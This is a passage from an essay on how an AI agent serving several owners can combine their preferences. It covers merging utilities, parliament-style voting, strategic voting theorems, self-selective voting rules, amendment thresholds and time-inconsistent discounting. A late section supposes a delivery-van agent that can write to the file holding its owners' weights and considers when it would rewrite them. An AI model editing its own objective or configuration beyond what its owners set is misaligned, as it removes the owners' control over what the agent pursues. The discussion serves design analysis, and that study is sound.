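His simplest example is "I cut, you choose". Alice divides the cake and Bob takes the piece he prefers, so each can guarantee themselves at least half by their own measure without trusting the other. But Alice can gain by cutting strategically if she knows Bob's tastes. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half vanilla, Alice likes both equally, and she knows that Bob eats only chocolate. She can put just over half the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the first piece, which is worth more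 than half the cake to him, and Alice gets almost three quarters of the cake.

For an agent made of many members, Ngo suggests a different mechanism for each part of a decision:

- *Markets for beliefs.* Members trade on predictions, as in logical induction, and a member who spots an inconsistency can profit by correcting it.
- *Auctions for plans.* Members bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward it earns. A member who expects a reward of 7 and bids 9 loses 2.
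- *Votes for values.* A market can't settle what is worth pursuing, because no later event shows which member was right.

Plans need an auction because their parts have to fit together. A member who expects a clinic timetable can profit from predicting any single trip, but half a clinic timetable combined with half a school timetable may not be useful to anyone.

This division of labour lets the agent learn from a proof without changing how many votes Alice and Bob have, which avoids the worst problem with shifting weights. But the auctions can reintroduce that problem. If Alice has a faster computer, she can estimate rewards more accurately, accumulate money and outbid Bob for most of the plans. A commenter added that a member might also overbid on purpose, to mislead the others and gain later. Ngo describes the scheme as tentative, and nobody has proved that bargaining members would arrive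 at it.

### Voting on values

For the votes, Ngo draws on *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021), which describes an imaginary parliament for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Drawing one ballot at random has the same effect, so this is also known as random-ballot voting.

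In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira has to choose pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. Of 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and favour the pie, which Kira would enjoy most. Another 30 also care about pigs but not clams, 10 care about all animals, and 20 follow a rule against eating pork. Under plurality voting, the pie could win with 40 votes. If one ballot drawn at random decided the outcome, the pie would have a 40 per cent chance, so its supporters would risk losing and the other 60 delegates would risk getting the pie. Both sides would have a reason to make concessions, and Newberry and Ord expect them to settle on the curry, to which nobody strongly objects.

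A parliament can also choose compromises that no weighted sum would select. Suppose one plan gives Alice 10 and Bob 1, another gives Alice 1 and Bob 10, and a third gives each of them 5. With equal weights, the first two plans each score 5.5 and the third scores 5. Unequal weights raise the score of one of the first two plans and leave the third at 5. A supporter of merging would have the owners toss a coin between the first two plans, which gives each owner half a unit more expected utility than the third plan. But the toss leaves one of them with 1 and a motive to break the agreement, a risk that the third plan removes.

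The random ballot may select an option that almost everyone hates. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain as if the agent will draw a ballot at random, but the agent then chooses the option with the most votes. Unlike imaginary delegates, real members could discover the trick if they were able to read the agent's code. A majority that knew it was going to win would then have no reason to compromise.

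Voting on one decision at a time also misses trades that would benefit both sides. Suppose Alice and Bob have equal votes on two questions. Winning the first is worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob, and winning the second is worth 10 to Alice and 1 to Bob. Each expects 5.5 if they vote separately but gets 10 if they trade votes. A single vote on all future decisions would allow every such trade, but the members would need to foresee every decision, which Ngo's approach was meant to avoid.

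### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that no ordinary voting rule can guarantee honest voting unless it makes one member a dictator. If a rule without a dictator accepts every profile of rankings, always names a single winner without using chance, and can name at least three different options, then for some profile a member gets a better result by submitting a false ranking.

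In the earlier cycle of three jobs, for example, Alice ranks clinics first, schools second and the food bank last. If the agent holds a vote between clinics and schools, and then between the winner and the food bank, the food bank wins if everyone votes honestly. If Alice pretends to prefer schools to clinics, schools win both votes and she gets her second choice.

The theorem implies that Ngo's votes on values can keep members honest only if the designer restricts each vote to two options, restricts the rankings that members may submit, or uses chance. Majority voting between two options keeps members honest, but whoever picks the options gains influence. A random ballot also keeps members honest if they can't make deals, because a ballot matters only when the agent draws it, and it then decides the result. But the deals that make the parliament attractive remove this protection. Ngo notes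 that members would start from extreme positions so that others would offer them more to compromise.

Newberry and Ord avoid the theorem by assuming that the delegates don't vote strategically, which is reasonable for imaginary delegates. Members that can calculate might vote strategically, but the theorem only shows that an opportunity to gain by doing so exists. Finding it may take a long search and good information about the other members. In the example, Alice has to predict how Bob and Carol will vote. So the member with the most computing power is likely to benefit most from a rule that can be manipulated.

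Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, study when every member gains from joining a group. They represent each member by a probability distribution that gives higher probabilities to the outcomes the member favours. A member's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. The group can average its members' distributions, which amounts to a random ballot, or take their weighted geometric average and rescale it so that the probabilities add up to 1.

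Suppose Alice gives 80 per cent to a mixed timetable, 19 to clinics only and 1 to schools only, while Bob gives 80 to the mixed timetable, 1 to clinics only and 19 to schools only.

| Distribution over outcomes | Mixed | Clinics | Schools | Alice's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's own | 80% | 19% | 1% | −0.54 |
| Ordinary average | 80% | 10% | 10% | −0.81 |
| Geometric average | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.51 |

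Bob's results are the same by symmetry, so both gain from the geometric average and both lose from the ordinary one. Lee and colleagues prove that an ordinary average can never make some members better off without making others worse off. With two outcomes, the geometric average of two members who differ can't do this either, which fits the original choice between clinics and schools. With three or more outcomes, the geometric average sometimes can, though for some groups no choice of weights achieves it.

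Logarithms suit language models, which are trained to give high probability to the text that actually follows, but are less natural for Alice and Bob. The comparison also assumes that Alice on her own would pick outcomes at random from her distribution, but she could choose the mixed timetable every time.

### Building the merged agent together

Supporters of merging have an answer to the problem of broken promises. Tim Freeman suggested that two AIs could jointly supervise the construction of a third. Both check that it runs the agreed program, and then each transfers its resources to it and shuts down. They can program the new agent to act exactly as Alice's agent would if Bob's fails to transfer its resources, and exactly as Bob's would if Alice's fails. Neither side then gains by holding back, and after the handover the losing side no longer exists as a separate agent that could back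 out.

Ngo replies that this works only if the members' programs contain explicit utility functions. If a member is a neural network that nobody can interpret, the other side can watch every step of the construction and still not know which utility function to put in the weighted sum.

Owners that are programs can cheat even under perfect inspection by rewriting their utility functions beforehand. Suppose Alice and Bob are two such owners with linear utilities, and they divide a cake using the Nash solution, which gives each of them half. If Alice first changes herself to care only about cake beyond the first 60 per cent, the product of their gains becomes (x − 0.6)(1 − x), where x is her share. This is highest when she gets 80 per cent. An inspector would find her new preferences sincere. If Bob makes the same change, no division gives both of them anything they value, and the deal collapses.

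The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on conflict between AI systems, describes a similar danger. Two AIs might each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If verifying such a commitment takes time, both could commit before seeing what the other has done. The group is studying "safe Pareto improvements", changes to the way agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. These changes are meant to make a clash less harmful without requiring the parties to agree on what is fair. The group warns that parties may not adopt them, and that an early commitment may rule them out.

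Another defence is to base the merger on the utilities members had before bargaining began. Wei Dai suggested that highly capable AIs could infer these from records of how each was trained. Ngo doubts this because the AI under investigation would be equally good at hiding its past, and a sincere change of goals can look just like better concealment.

Dai's larger worry is that merging might become too easy for agents with explicit utility functions. Others, including humans, would then feel pressure to turn their values into such a function, perhaps before they understand what they want, so that they could join a powerful coalition or defend themselves against one. Ngo sees a precedent in companies, which can merge relatively easily because they come close to having one stated goal, shareholder value. Royal marriages likewise united countries by treating each country's interests as those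 of its ruling family.

Alice would face a small version of this pressure if Bob demanded that she put a final number on partial clinic service by Monday. She could give one, but the merged agent would keep using it even after she changed her mind. Ngo hopes that agents will cooperate to resist the pressure, since few of them want simpler goals and the universe has enough resources for many bargains. Another participant accepted that agents might not need to simplify their goals but gave little weight to the size of the universe, because someone whose utility is linear in resources always wants more of them.

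### Whether a committee would merge anyway

A lasting procedure might also turn into a merged utility function without anyone planning it. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that committee members have a motive to sign contracts until the committee behaves like a single maximiser. Wentworth had earlier argued the opposite, but changed his mind after an objection from Nate Soares.

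In their example, John and David share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. The committee won't swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom, but it isn't indifferent between them, so its preferences are incomplete.

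Suppose that a quarter of the time John and David have mushroom and can switch to anchovy, and the rest of the time they have anchovy and can switch to pepperoni. With both vetoes in place, John's expected utility is 1.25 and David's is 2.5. If both give up their vetoes, John's rises to 2.5 but David's falls to 2.25. So they sign a contract under which John gives up his veto for certain and David loses his with a probability of one third. Compared with keeping both vetoes, they have anchovy just as often, but pepperoni replaces mushroom, which raises John's expected utility to 1.5 and David's to 2.75.

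Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only preferences a utility function can represent are stable against such contracts. They present this as an informal argument and list several gaps in it. John and David need to agree on how often each offer will come up, and if they don't, they may have to add bets to the contract. They may also accept a topping they dislike so they can trade it later, and then the contract has to cover whole policies. A commenter added that members may care about the cost of making the deal, or about how it uses chance, and could prefer to stay as they are. Ngo's objection also applies to the contract. If David loses the draw, he expects 2.25 for as long as he honours the contract, but he would expect 3 if he took his veto back while John kept to his side, because they would always end up with anchovy.

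The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes a more general claim, that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility must sometimes choose a plan that is worse by its own standards. He points out that the theorems people cite for this, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, assume complete preferences or aren't about such losses. The usual argument for completeness describes an agent that can't compare a full clinic timetable with a school timetable. It swaps the clinic timetable for the school one, then swaps that for a shortened clinic timetable, which is worse than the one it started with. Thornley's remedy is for the agent never to choose an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), many decision theorists accept that rationality doesn't require complete preferences, only preferences that one could complete consistently.

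*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) turns this policy into a formal rule. The agent looks ahead, picks any plan that no other available plan beats, and never moves to something worse than a plan it passed up. Petersen proves that such an agent avoids sure losses, even under uncertainty, without acting against its preferences. Wentworth replies that once the agent has picked a plan, it still behaves as though its preferences were complete, so the rule only makes the completion happen at the start. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it could have gone to either one.

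Both are partly right about the van agent's position. If the agent picks a plan for the season, Bob will see it act as if its weights were fixed, and the fact that it might have picked another plan doesn't help him. But unlike a merged agent, it hasn't committed itself to those weights for next season. A committee therefore needn't lose anything by staying a committee if it plans ahead. Soares's example shows what happens if it doesn't. Suppose the owners will receive one of two offers with equal probability: Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the reverse. If each vetoes the offer that would cost them a dollar, they get nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each has an expected gain of almost $500,000.

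### When each design fits

Merging works best when members know their own utilities, can verify each other's and can't back out. Alice and Bob nearly meet these conditions for a single season. They have two jobs and one unfinished calculation, and a wide range of weights leads to the same policy. They should merge their preferences for that season before the agent finishes the calculation, and agree on the scales in advance so that neither can gain by inflating the numbers.

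A lasting procedure is better if the agent will run the fleet for decades, take on jobs that nobody has thought of yet and serve owners who are still learning what they want. It is also better if an owner who loses could leave with half the vans. Its disadvantages are missed trades and strategic voting. The owners can miss fewer trades by voting on related decisions together.

If members can divide the resource, they may not need to agree on much. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant's *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* discusses donors who are unsure which moral theory is right and split their money between charities in proportion to their confidence in the theories that recommend each one. Drawing a random ballot for each small unit of the resource has nearly the same effect. If Alice has 60 per cent of the votes and the agent draws a ballot for each of 1,000 van-days, she will usually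 control between 570 and 630 of them. With one draw for the whole season, she has a 40 per cent chance of controlling none. Dividing the van-days makes sense only if a clinic service that runs on some days is still worth having.

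## Testing whether a voting rule would choose to keep itself

Owners who keep voting instead of merging their preferences can also vote on how they vote. We can therefore test a voting rule by asking whether the owners would keep it if they used that same rule to decide. Suppose the fleet has nine owners.

| Owners | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | clinics | schools | food bank |
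| Three | schools | food bank | clinics |
| Two | food bank | schools | clinics |

Plurality voting, which selects the option with the most first places, selects the clinics. The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, selects the schools, which get 12 points to the clinics' 8 and the food bank's 7. Suppose the owners use plurality and vote on whether to switch to Borda. If they care only about which job the vans do, the four who prefer clinics to schools vote to keep plurality and the other five vote for Borda. Plurality voting therefore selects the switch to Borda.

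The Borda count passes here because it also follows the majority when there are only two options, but it fails elsewhere. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (Hermida-Rivera and Kerman, 2025) gives an example with five voters. Three rank four options x, y, z, w, and two rank them y, z, w, x. Borda selects y and plurality selects x. Three of the five voters prefer x to y, so a society that used Borda would vote to switch to plurality.

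At some profiles, no rule that follows the majority between two options can pass this test. In the earlier cycle, majorities of Alice, Bob and Carol prefer clinics to schools, schools to the food bank, and the food bank to clinics. So whichever job a rule selects, two of the three owners prefer another one. If it selects the clinics, Bob and Carol prefer the food bank. The rule "do whatever Carol wants" selects the food bank, so Bob and Carol would vote to switch to that rule, which makes Carol a dictator.

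### Koray's theorem

Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, turned this test into a definition. Each member ranks the available rules by the options those rules would select at the current profile. A rule is self-selective at that profile if it selects itself when the members apply it to their rankings of the rules. It is universally self-selective if it does so at every profile, with any number of options, and against every finite list of rivals. Koray considered only neutral rules, which ignore the names of the options, so a rule for choosing among three jobs can also choose among three rules.

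Members are indifferent between two rules that select the same option. In such cases, a rule passes if it selects itself under at least one way of breaking the ties. Requiring it to select itself under every way of breaking them would make the test useless. If every rule on the list selected the same option, members could break their ties to produce any rankings of the rules, so a rule would pass only if it selected itself whatever the rankings were.

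Passing the test at a single profile means little. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* (Koray and Slinko, 2008) describes a profile of 19 voters and four options at which four rules choose four different winners. The rules are Borda, plurality, plurality with a run-off, and a rule that selects any option that beats all the others by a majority. Each rule also selects itself when the same voters choose among the four rules. Each option is the choice of exactly one rule, so the voters rank the rules in the same order as the options those rules choose. A neutral rule that selects option a must therefore select the rule that chose a, which is itself. A neutral rule can fail only if some option is the choice of no rule on the list, or of more than one.

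Koray proved that a neutral and unanimous rule is universally self-selective only if it is dictatorial. (A unanimous rule selects any option that everyone ranks first.) The proof shows that such a rule would produce a joint ranking that meets Arrow's conditions:

1. Suppose the rule selects the clinics from the three jobs. Choose a rival that selects the schools. The owners' rankings of the two rules are copies of their rankings of clinics and schools. Since the rule must select itself, it must also select the clinics when clinics and schools are the only jobs available. With more rivals, the same argument shows that removing losing options never changes the winner. Plurality fails this condition in the first example. Without the food bank, the schools beat the clinics by five votes to four, which is also the count in the vote on the rules.
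2. Build a joint ranking by putting one option above another if the rule selects it when those two are the only options. The result depends only on how the members rank those two options, which is Arrow's independence condition.
3. This ranking cannot contain a cycle. Suppose it put clinics above schools, schools above the food bank, and the food bank above clinics. The rule must still select one of the three, say the clinics. By the first step, the clinics would still win after the schools dropped out, but the cycle says that the food bank beats them.
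4. Unanimity gives the Pareto condition. The joint ranking now meets all of Arrow's other conditions, so his theorem implies that there is a dictator.

Conversely, every dictatorship passes the test. The dictator ranks rules by what they select, and no rule can select anything he prefers to his first choice, which his dictatorship already selects. Koray also showed that a neutral and unanimous rule is universally self-selective exactly when it satisfies independence and no voter can gain by submitting a false ranking. This connects his result to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem.

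The weakest part of Koray's model is that the voters are short-sighted. Bob helps to make Carol a dictator because he prefers the food bank to the clinics today, although she would also control every later decision. Koray and Slinko mention a different approach by Houy, in which voters judge rules on their own merits and may reject a dictatorship even when they would gain from it. Koray and Slinko think a better theory might combine the two approaches.

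### Easier versions of the test

Koray's test sets a rule against every possible rival, including rules that no group would consider. Koray and Slinko therefore assume the group has a constitution banning any rule that can select an option when everyone prefers another. With at least three members, the only rules that then pass are dictatorships and rules that select whichever Pareto-optimal option a particular member likes least. Koray and Slinko point out that the second kind always gives an efficient result, which depends on everyone's preferences and gives nobody an unfair advantage.

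However, such a rule gives that member a strong reason to lie. If Alice has this role in the cycle of three jobs, the rule selects the food bank, her last choice. Suppose she instead reports her ranking in reverse, with the food bank first and the clinics last. Everyone now appears to prefer the food bank to the clinics, so the clinics are no longer Pareto-optimal. Of the two jobs left, she appears to like the schools less, so the rule selects the schools, which are actually her second choice.

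Another way to relax the test is to let a rule select any member of an approved family of rules. *Universally Selection-Closed Families of Social Choice Functions* (Şenocak, 2009) gives an example with four voters in which the Borda count and a version of majority voting each select the other. Neither passes Koray's test there, but a group that approved of both might not mind. But Şenocak proves that a family passes at every profile only if it is the family of all neutral rules, which passes trivially, or consists of dictatorships and rules that always select one member's last choice.

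A third way is to consider one rival at a time, as countries usually do. New Zealand's voters chose a mixed proportional system over first-past-the-post in 1993, with about 54 per cent of the vote, and British voters kept first-past-the-post in 2011 with 67.9 per cent. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman asked whether Koray's theorem still holds if a rule only has to win votes of this kind, held under the rule itself. They proved that a neutral rule passes this pairwise test exactly when it passes Koray's. The first step of Koray's proof shows why. Passing the pairwise test is enough to ensure that the option a rule selects would also win against any other option alone. If removing some losing options made a different option win, that option would have to beat the original winner in a direct contest, but the original winner wins that contest.

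Hermida-Rivera and Kerman also found an exception. Suppose that every profile that can arise has a strong Condorcet winner, an option that more than half of the members prefer to each of the others. Then the rule that selects this option is the only neutral and unanimous rule treating all members alike that passes both tests. It passes because any rival rule selects either the same option or one that a majority likes less. Every other such rule fails because at some profile it selects a different option, and a majority would then vote to replace it.

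In the example with nine owners, the schools are the strong Condorcet winner, beating the clinics by five votes to four and the food bank by seven to two. With three members and three options, cycles are fairly rare, occurring in only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of strict rankings. But real owners' rankings aren't random, so a designer who relies on the exception needs some reason to think that cycles won't occur.

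### Drawing the rule by lot

The theorems so far concern rules that don't use chance. *Self-Equivalent Voting Rules* (Hermida-Rivera, 2025) extends the test to rules that do. A rule that uses chance works like a lottery over ordinary rules. It is self-equivalent if the members can use it to choose among ordinary rules and each is chosen with the same probability as in that lottery, so that using the rule to choose a rule changes nothing.

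Hermida-Rivera combines this with four democratic conditions:

- Anonymity: the result doesn't depend on which member submitted which ranking.
- Efficiency: an option has no chance if every member prefers some other option to it.
- Monotonicity: an option's chance never falls because members rank it higher.
- Neutrality: the names of the options don't matter.

He proves that only the uniform random dictatorship meets all five conditions. This is the random ballot from the previous section, in which each member has an equal chance of deciding. With three owners, each owner's favourite rule is their own dictatorship, because only that guarantees their first choice. If the owners draw a ballot to choose the rule, each dictatorship has a one-third chance, the same chance each owner had of deciding directly.

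The first step, as in Koray's proof, is a form of independence, here meaning that removing options with zero probability leaves the other probabilities unchanged. An option's probability therefore depends only on which members rank it first. Hermida-Rivera then shows that the probabilities separate groups can secure for an option add up. If Alice and Bob can each, acting alone, secure a probability of one third for their favourite, they can secure two thirds when they agree. Anonymity makes every member's share of the probability equal.

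This stability has a serious drawback. With the nine owners, the random ballot gives the schools only a one-third chance, although a majority prefers them to each of the other two jobs. The food bank has a two-in-nine chance, although seven of the nine owners prefer the schools to it. Hermida-Rivera suggests that this helps explain why most democracies choose their voting rules by some other rule, or in votes between just two rules.

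### A separate rule for amendments

Many constitutions require more votes to change the voting rule than to make ordinary decisions. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson (2004) study when such arrangements last. In their model, members vote on proposals to change the status quo, and a voting rule is the number of votes a proposal needs to pass. Members choose this number before they know which proposals will come up. Each member supports a proposal with some probability, independently of the others, and wants the result to match their own vote as often as possible.

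A member's best threshold is the smallest number k such that, if exactly k members supported a proposal, she would probably be one of them. This threshold depends on how her probability of supporting a change compares with the other members'. If everyone has the same probability, even one as low as 1 per cent, they all prefer simple majority, because each member is more likely to be in the larger group than in the smaller one, whether the larger group supports the change or opposes it.

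A threshold of s votes is self-stable if no other threshold has the support of s or more members. Barberà and Jackson show that a self-stable threshold exists if all members have the same probability, or if there are only two types of member. With three types, one may not exist. In their example, five members have the following probabilities.

| Member | Probability of supporting a change | Best threshold |
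|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3/8 | 3 |
| 5 | 3/16 | 4 |

If the threshold is 3, members 1, 2 and 3 have enough votes to lower it to 2. Once it is 2, members 4 and 5 have enough votes to raise it back to 3. If it is 4, the first four members lower it to 3. If it is 1 or 5, everyone wants to change it.

The members who start this cycle gain very little. Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 raises the chance that members 1, 2 and 3 get their way by only 1/512 each, or about 0.2 percentage points. It lowers member 4's chance by about 11 points and member 5's by about 25. Simple majority would therefore survive if changing the rule took even a little effort. Barberà and Jackson note that the problem doesn't depend on these exact probabilities, but that it affects less than half of all possible groups. If a group has no self-stable threshold, its mirror image always has one. In the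 mirror-image group, each member who supported changes with probability p supports them with probability 1 − p instead.

A constitution in their sense has two thresholds, one for ordinary decisions and one for changing the first. It is self-stable if no change to the ordinary threshold has enough support to meet the second. For every group, simple majority for ordinary decisions combined with unanimity for amendments is self-stable. Simple majority maximizes the sum of the members' chances of getting their way, so a change that helps some members hurts at least one other, who can block it. In the example above, requiring four votes for amendments would protect simple majority without unanimity, because only three members want a lower threshold and only one wants a higher one.

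The common combination of a simple majority for ordinary decisions and two-thirds for amendments can fail this test. Suppose that in a group of 16, five members each support 1 per cent of proposals and the other eleven each support 99 per cent. If exactly six members support a proposal, they almost certainly all belong to the eleven. Each of the eleven is therefore more likely than not to be among the six, so each would like six votes to be enough. Eleven is more than two-thirds of 16, so they can lower the threshold from nine to six.

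A voting rule is even less stable when changing it takes a smaller majority than the rule itself requires. Until 2000, California required two thirds of voters to approve certain school bonds and taxes, but a simple majority could change this requirement. That year, 53.4 per cent of voters approved a measure that lowered the threshold to 55 per cent.

Barberà and Jackson avoid Koray's impossibility because they require less of a rule. The status quo stays unless enough members vote against it, and the only alternatives are other thresholds, so nobody can propose a dictatorship. Their members also choose a rule for future decisions they can't yet foresee, which makes them less short-sighted than Koray's.

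These constitutions protect the rule for ordinary decisions but not the amendment rule. Under most real constitutions, the amendment rule also applies to itself, so a group that can't change the ordinary rule directly might first make amendments easier. Hermida-Rivera's *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* (2025) requires both rules to be protected. It also makes reform easier, because a reform needs only to benefit one member of a group with enough votes and harm no other member, whereas Barberà and Jackson require every member to gain.

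In this model, members care only about their own power. They prefer a vote that can sometimes decide the result to one that never can, and no rule is better than another for everyone. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol use majority voting. Alice and Bob have enough votes to replace it with a rule under which the two of them decide everything by agreement. Carol would lose all her power, so someone else must gain. Alice and Bob have the same position as each other under each rule, so they would both gain.

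Hermida-Rivera proves that any rule that is stable in this sense gives at least one member a veto. A rule that requires the agreement of a fixed group and nobody else is always stable. Majority voting with a two-thirds rule for amendments isn't stable, because six of nine owners could pass an amendment that shuts out the other three. Majority voting with unanimity for amendments is stable, as Barberà and Jackson also found. Real legislatures rarely vote to strip a minority of its votes. Hermida-Rivera credits political parties with making legislatures' constitutions stable, but another explanation is that legislators care about things other than power.

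A constitution can also have a rule for changing the amendment rule, another for changing that rule, and so on. *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* cites work by Kultti and Miettinen on constitutions with any number of levels. They found that in stable constitutions, all the rules from the second level up are generally the same, so a designer rarely needs more than two rules.

### Voting on rules before finishing the calculations

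Koray assumes that voters know what every rule would select. Koray and Slinko state this assumption as complete information about the voters' preferences, but the voters must also have computed what each rule selects given those preferences. For a rule such as Kemeny's, this can take too long even when everyone's ranking is public. None of the theorems above covers members who can only estimate what a rule would select or what its choice would be worth to them. The rest of this section is therefore an inference from Koray's definition, with constructed examples.

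In the example of the nine owners, Dana is one of the two who rank the food bank first. The food bank is worth 10 to her and the schools are worth 4. The clinics are worth 8 to her if some route reaches all forty of them within a working day, and 2 if none does. The other eight owners' rankings don't depend on whether such a route exists.

At even odds that the route exists, the clinics are worth 5 to Dana, so she ranks them above the schools. Plurality still selects the clinics, and Borda still selects the schools, with 11 points to the clinics' 9 and the food bank's 7. Dana now prefers plurality's result, so the owners vote five to four to keep plurality. If the agent then finds that there is no route, the clinics' worth to Dana falls to 2 and her ranking becomes the one in the table. The owners then vote five to four to abandon plurality, although none of them has changed their mind about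 what matters.

Plurality is safe here only while Dana gives the route a probability above one third, so the timing of the vote matters. An owner who wants the clinics and has privately discovered that there is no route should call a vote on the rules at once, to try to settle the question for the season. An owner who wants the schools should publish the calculation before the vote.

A second problem arises when the owners don't know what a rival rule would select. Suppose the current rule selects the schools and the owners have narrowed the rival's choice down to the food bank or the clinics. Even after Dana learns that there is no route, her ranking doesn't determine which rule she prefers. The schools are worth 4 to her and the rival, at even odds, is worth 6, so she would switch. If the schools were worth 7 to her, her ranking would be the same but she would keep the current rule. Koray's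 definition uses only rankings, so it can't settle such cases.

The owners may not know whether two rules are different. Koray and Slinko stress that a rule can't appear twice on the list of candidates. Two programs that always select the same option are the same rule, but there is no general method for telling whether two programs always agree. Owners might therefore vote to replace a rule with another description of the same rule, because they wrongly expect the second program to select something else.

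A theorem for such members would have to start from their utilities and their probabilities for what each rule would select, rather than from rankings. It would also have to specify how these estimates change as the calculations proceed, and whether a rule must survive a vote at every stage or only at some agreed time. It would need some limit on early estimates too, because otherwise Alice, Bob and Carol could each expect a complicated new rule to select their own favourite job and all vote for it, though at most one of them could be right.

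Uncertainty doesn't remove Koray's impossibility, because members who have finished every calculation are a special case of members with estimates. Requiring a rule to survive whatever the members know is therefore at least as strict as his requirement. A more encouraging theorem would have to cover only votes held while the members are still uncertain, as Barberà and Jackson's does. They point out that, for thresholds of at least a simple majority, changing the threshold no longer matters once members know how they will vote on a proposal. If the proposal has enough support to pass, its opponents are too few to raise the threshold, and if it doesn't, its supporters are too few to lower it.

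Their model doesn't directly apply to the unfinished calculation, however, because it assumes that members' chances of supporting a proposal are independent. One calculation can change many members' preferences at once. If it shows that there is no route, every owner who cares about the number of clinics served will think less of the clinic job. Under the independence assumption, Barberà and Jackson show that each member's support for a threshold falls steadily on either side of the one that is best for that member. Their other results depend on this, and they warn that some kinds of correlation could make it false.

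As a practical safeguard, the owners can still require more votes to change the voting rule. If a change took six of the nine votes, plurality would stay in place both before and after the calculation, since neither side ever has more than five. The drawback is that the owners would keep plurality even after a majority of them had good reason to replace it.

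## Testing whether the agent would rewrite itself

The van agent can also change the procedure, because it can write to the file that holds its numbers for Alice and Bob. Suppose it has proved that the route exists and is considering raising Bob's number from 1 to 2. If it judges the edit by the new numbers, the edit looks good, since the top score rises from 10 to 12. Raising Bob's number to a thousand would look even better. If it judges the edit by the current numbers, the edit would make it switch from a job worth 10 to one worth 6, so it leaves the file alone.

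A designer should therefore make the agent judge edits by its present objective, but the agent can still have reasons to edit itself. Its present objective may rank next month's options differently than its objective will next month. This is a fault in how the designer combined the owners' preferences, and it can arise even if the agent has finished every calculation. The agent may also doubt that its later self will choose well, even if its objective never changes.

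### Owners who differ in patience

A member's discount factor is the number that multiplies the value of a benefit for each step of delay. Suppose Alice's is 0.9 per month and Bob's is 0.5. A garage offers to overhaul the vans, which is worth 1 to each owner, or to do a better job a month later, which is worth 1.25 to each. Alice prefers to wait, since the delayed job is worth 1.25 × 0.9 = 1.125 to her, but Bob doesn't, since it is worth only 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.625 to him. Postponing both options equally wouldn't change either owner's preference, because it would multiply both of that owner's values by the same number.

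The agent averages the owners' discounted values, and its preference does depend on the distance.

| Months until the earlier overhaul | Value of the earlier overhaul | Value of the later one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.663 |
| 2 | 0.530 | 0.534 |
| 10 | 0.175 | 0.196 |

Ten months ahead, the agent plans to wait for the better overhaul, but when the time comes it takes the earlier one. Bob's impatience strongly affects the choice when the benefits are near. At ten months, though, he values the earlier overhaul at only 0.001, while Alice values it at 0.349, so the plan follows her more patient preference. An agent that foresees this reversal has a motive to write "wait" into its file while it still prefers waiting.

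Other ways of combining the owners' preferences have the same fault. Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that if people share one stream of benefits and their time preferences differ at all, every Pareto-efficient method of combining their utilities is time-inconsistent unless it makes one member a dictator. The published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), adds that voting doesn't help, because any voting method without a dictator produces circular choices. The theorem also applies to a single agent, and Jackson and Yariv conclude in *Collective Time Preferences* that a decision maker with several "personalities" must be time-inconsistent. When they asked people in a laboratory to choose for a group, three quarters chose inconsistently by favouring the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent.

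### Keeping to the first plan

The theorem assumes that the agent applies the same rule each month and counts every delay from that month. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows how badly such an agent can do and how to fix it. In the paper's example, an agent has two aims, play and work. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5 per day. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9 per day. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

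| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to start working tomorrow. The next day it faces the same table, so it plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that no fixed weights can prevent this. He assumes that the members' preferences and the joint preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that the joint preferences are indifferent whenever every member is, and that every member counts. He also requires today's preferences about tomorrow's actions to match tomorrow's. The proof resembles the one about the bridge. Take two plans between which Bob is indifferent and Alice isn't. Only her preference affects the joint comparison, so the joint discount factor has to be hers:

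(Alice's weight) × (joint factor) = (Alice's weight) × 0.9.

Exchanging the owners' roles gives

(Bob's weight) × (joint factor) = (Bob's weight) × 0.5.

If neither weight is zero, no joint factor satisfies both equations.

Letting the weights depend on history fixes this. After each step, the agent multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor. In the example, after one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. A second day of play followed by work now scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, and working at once scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent works. The agent needs to store only one extra number per member.

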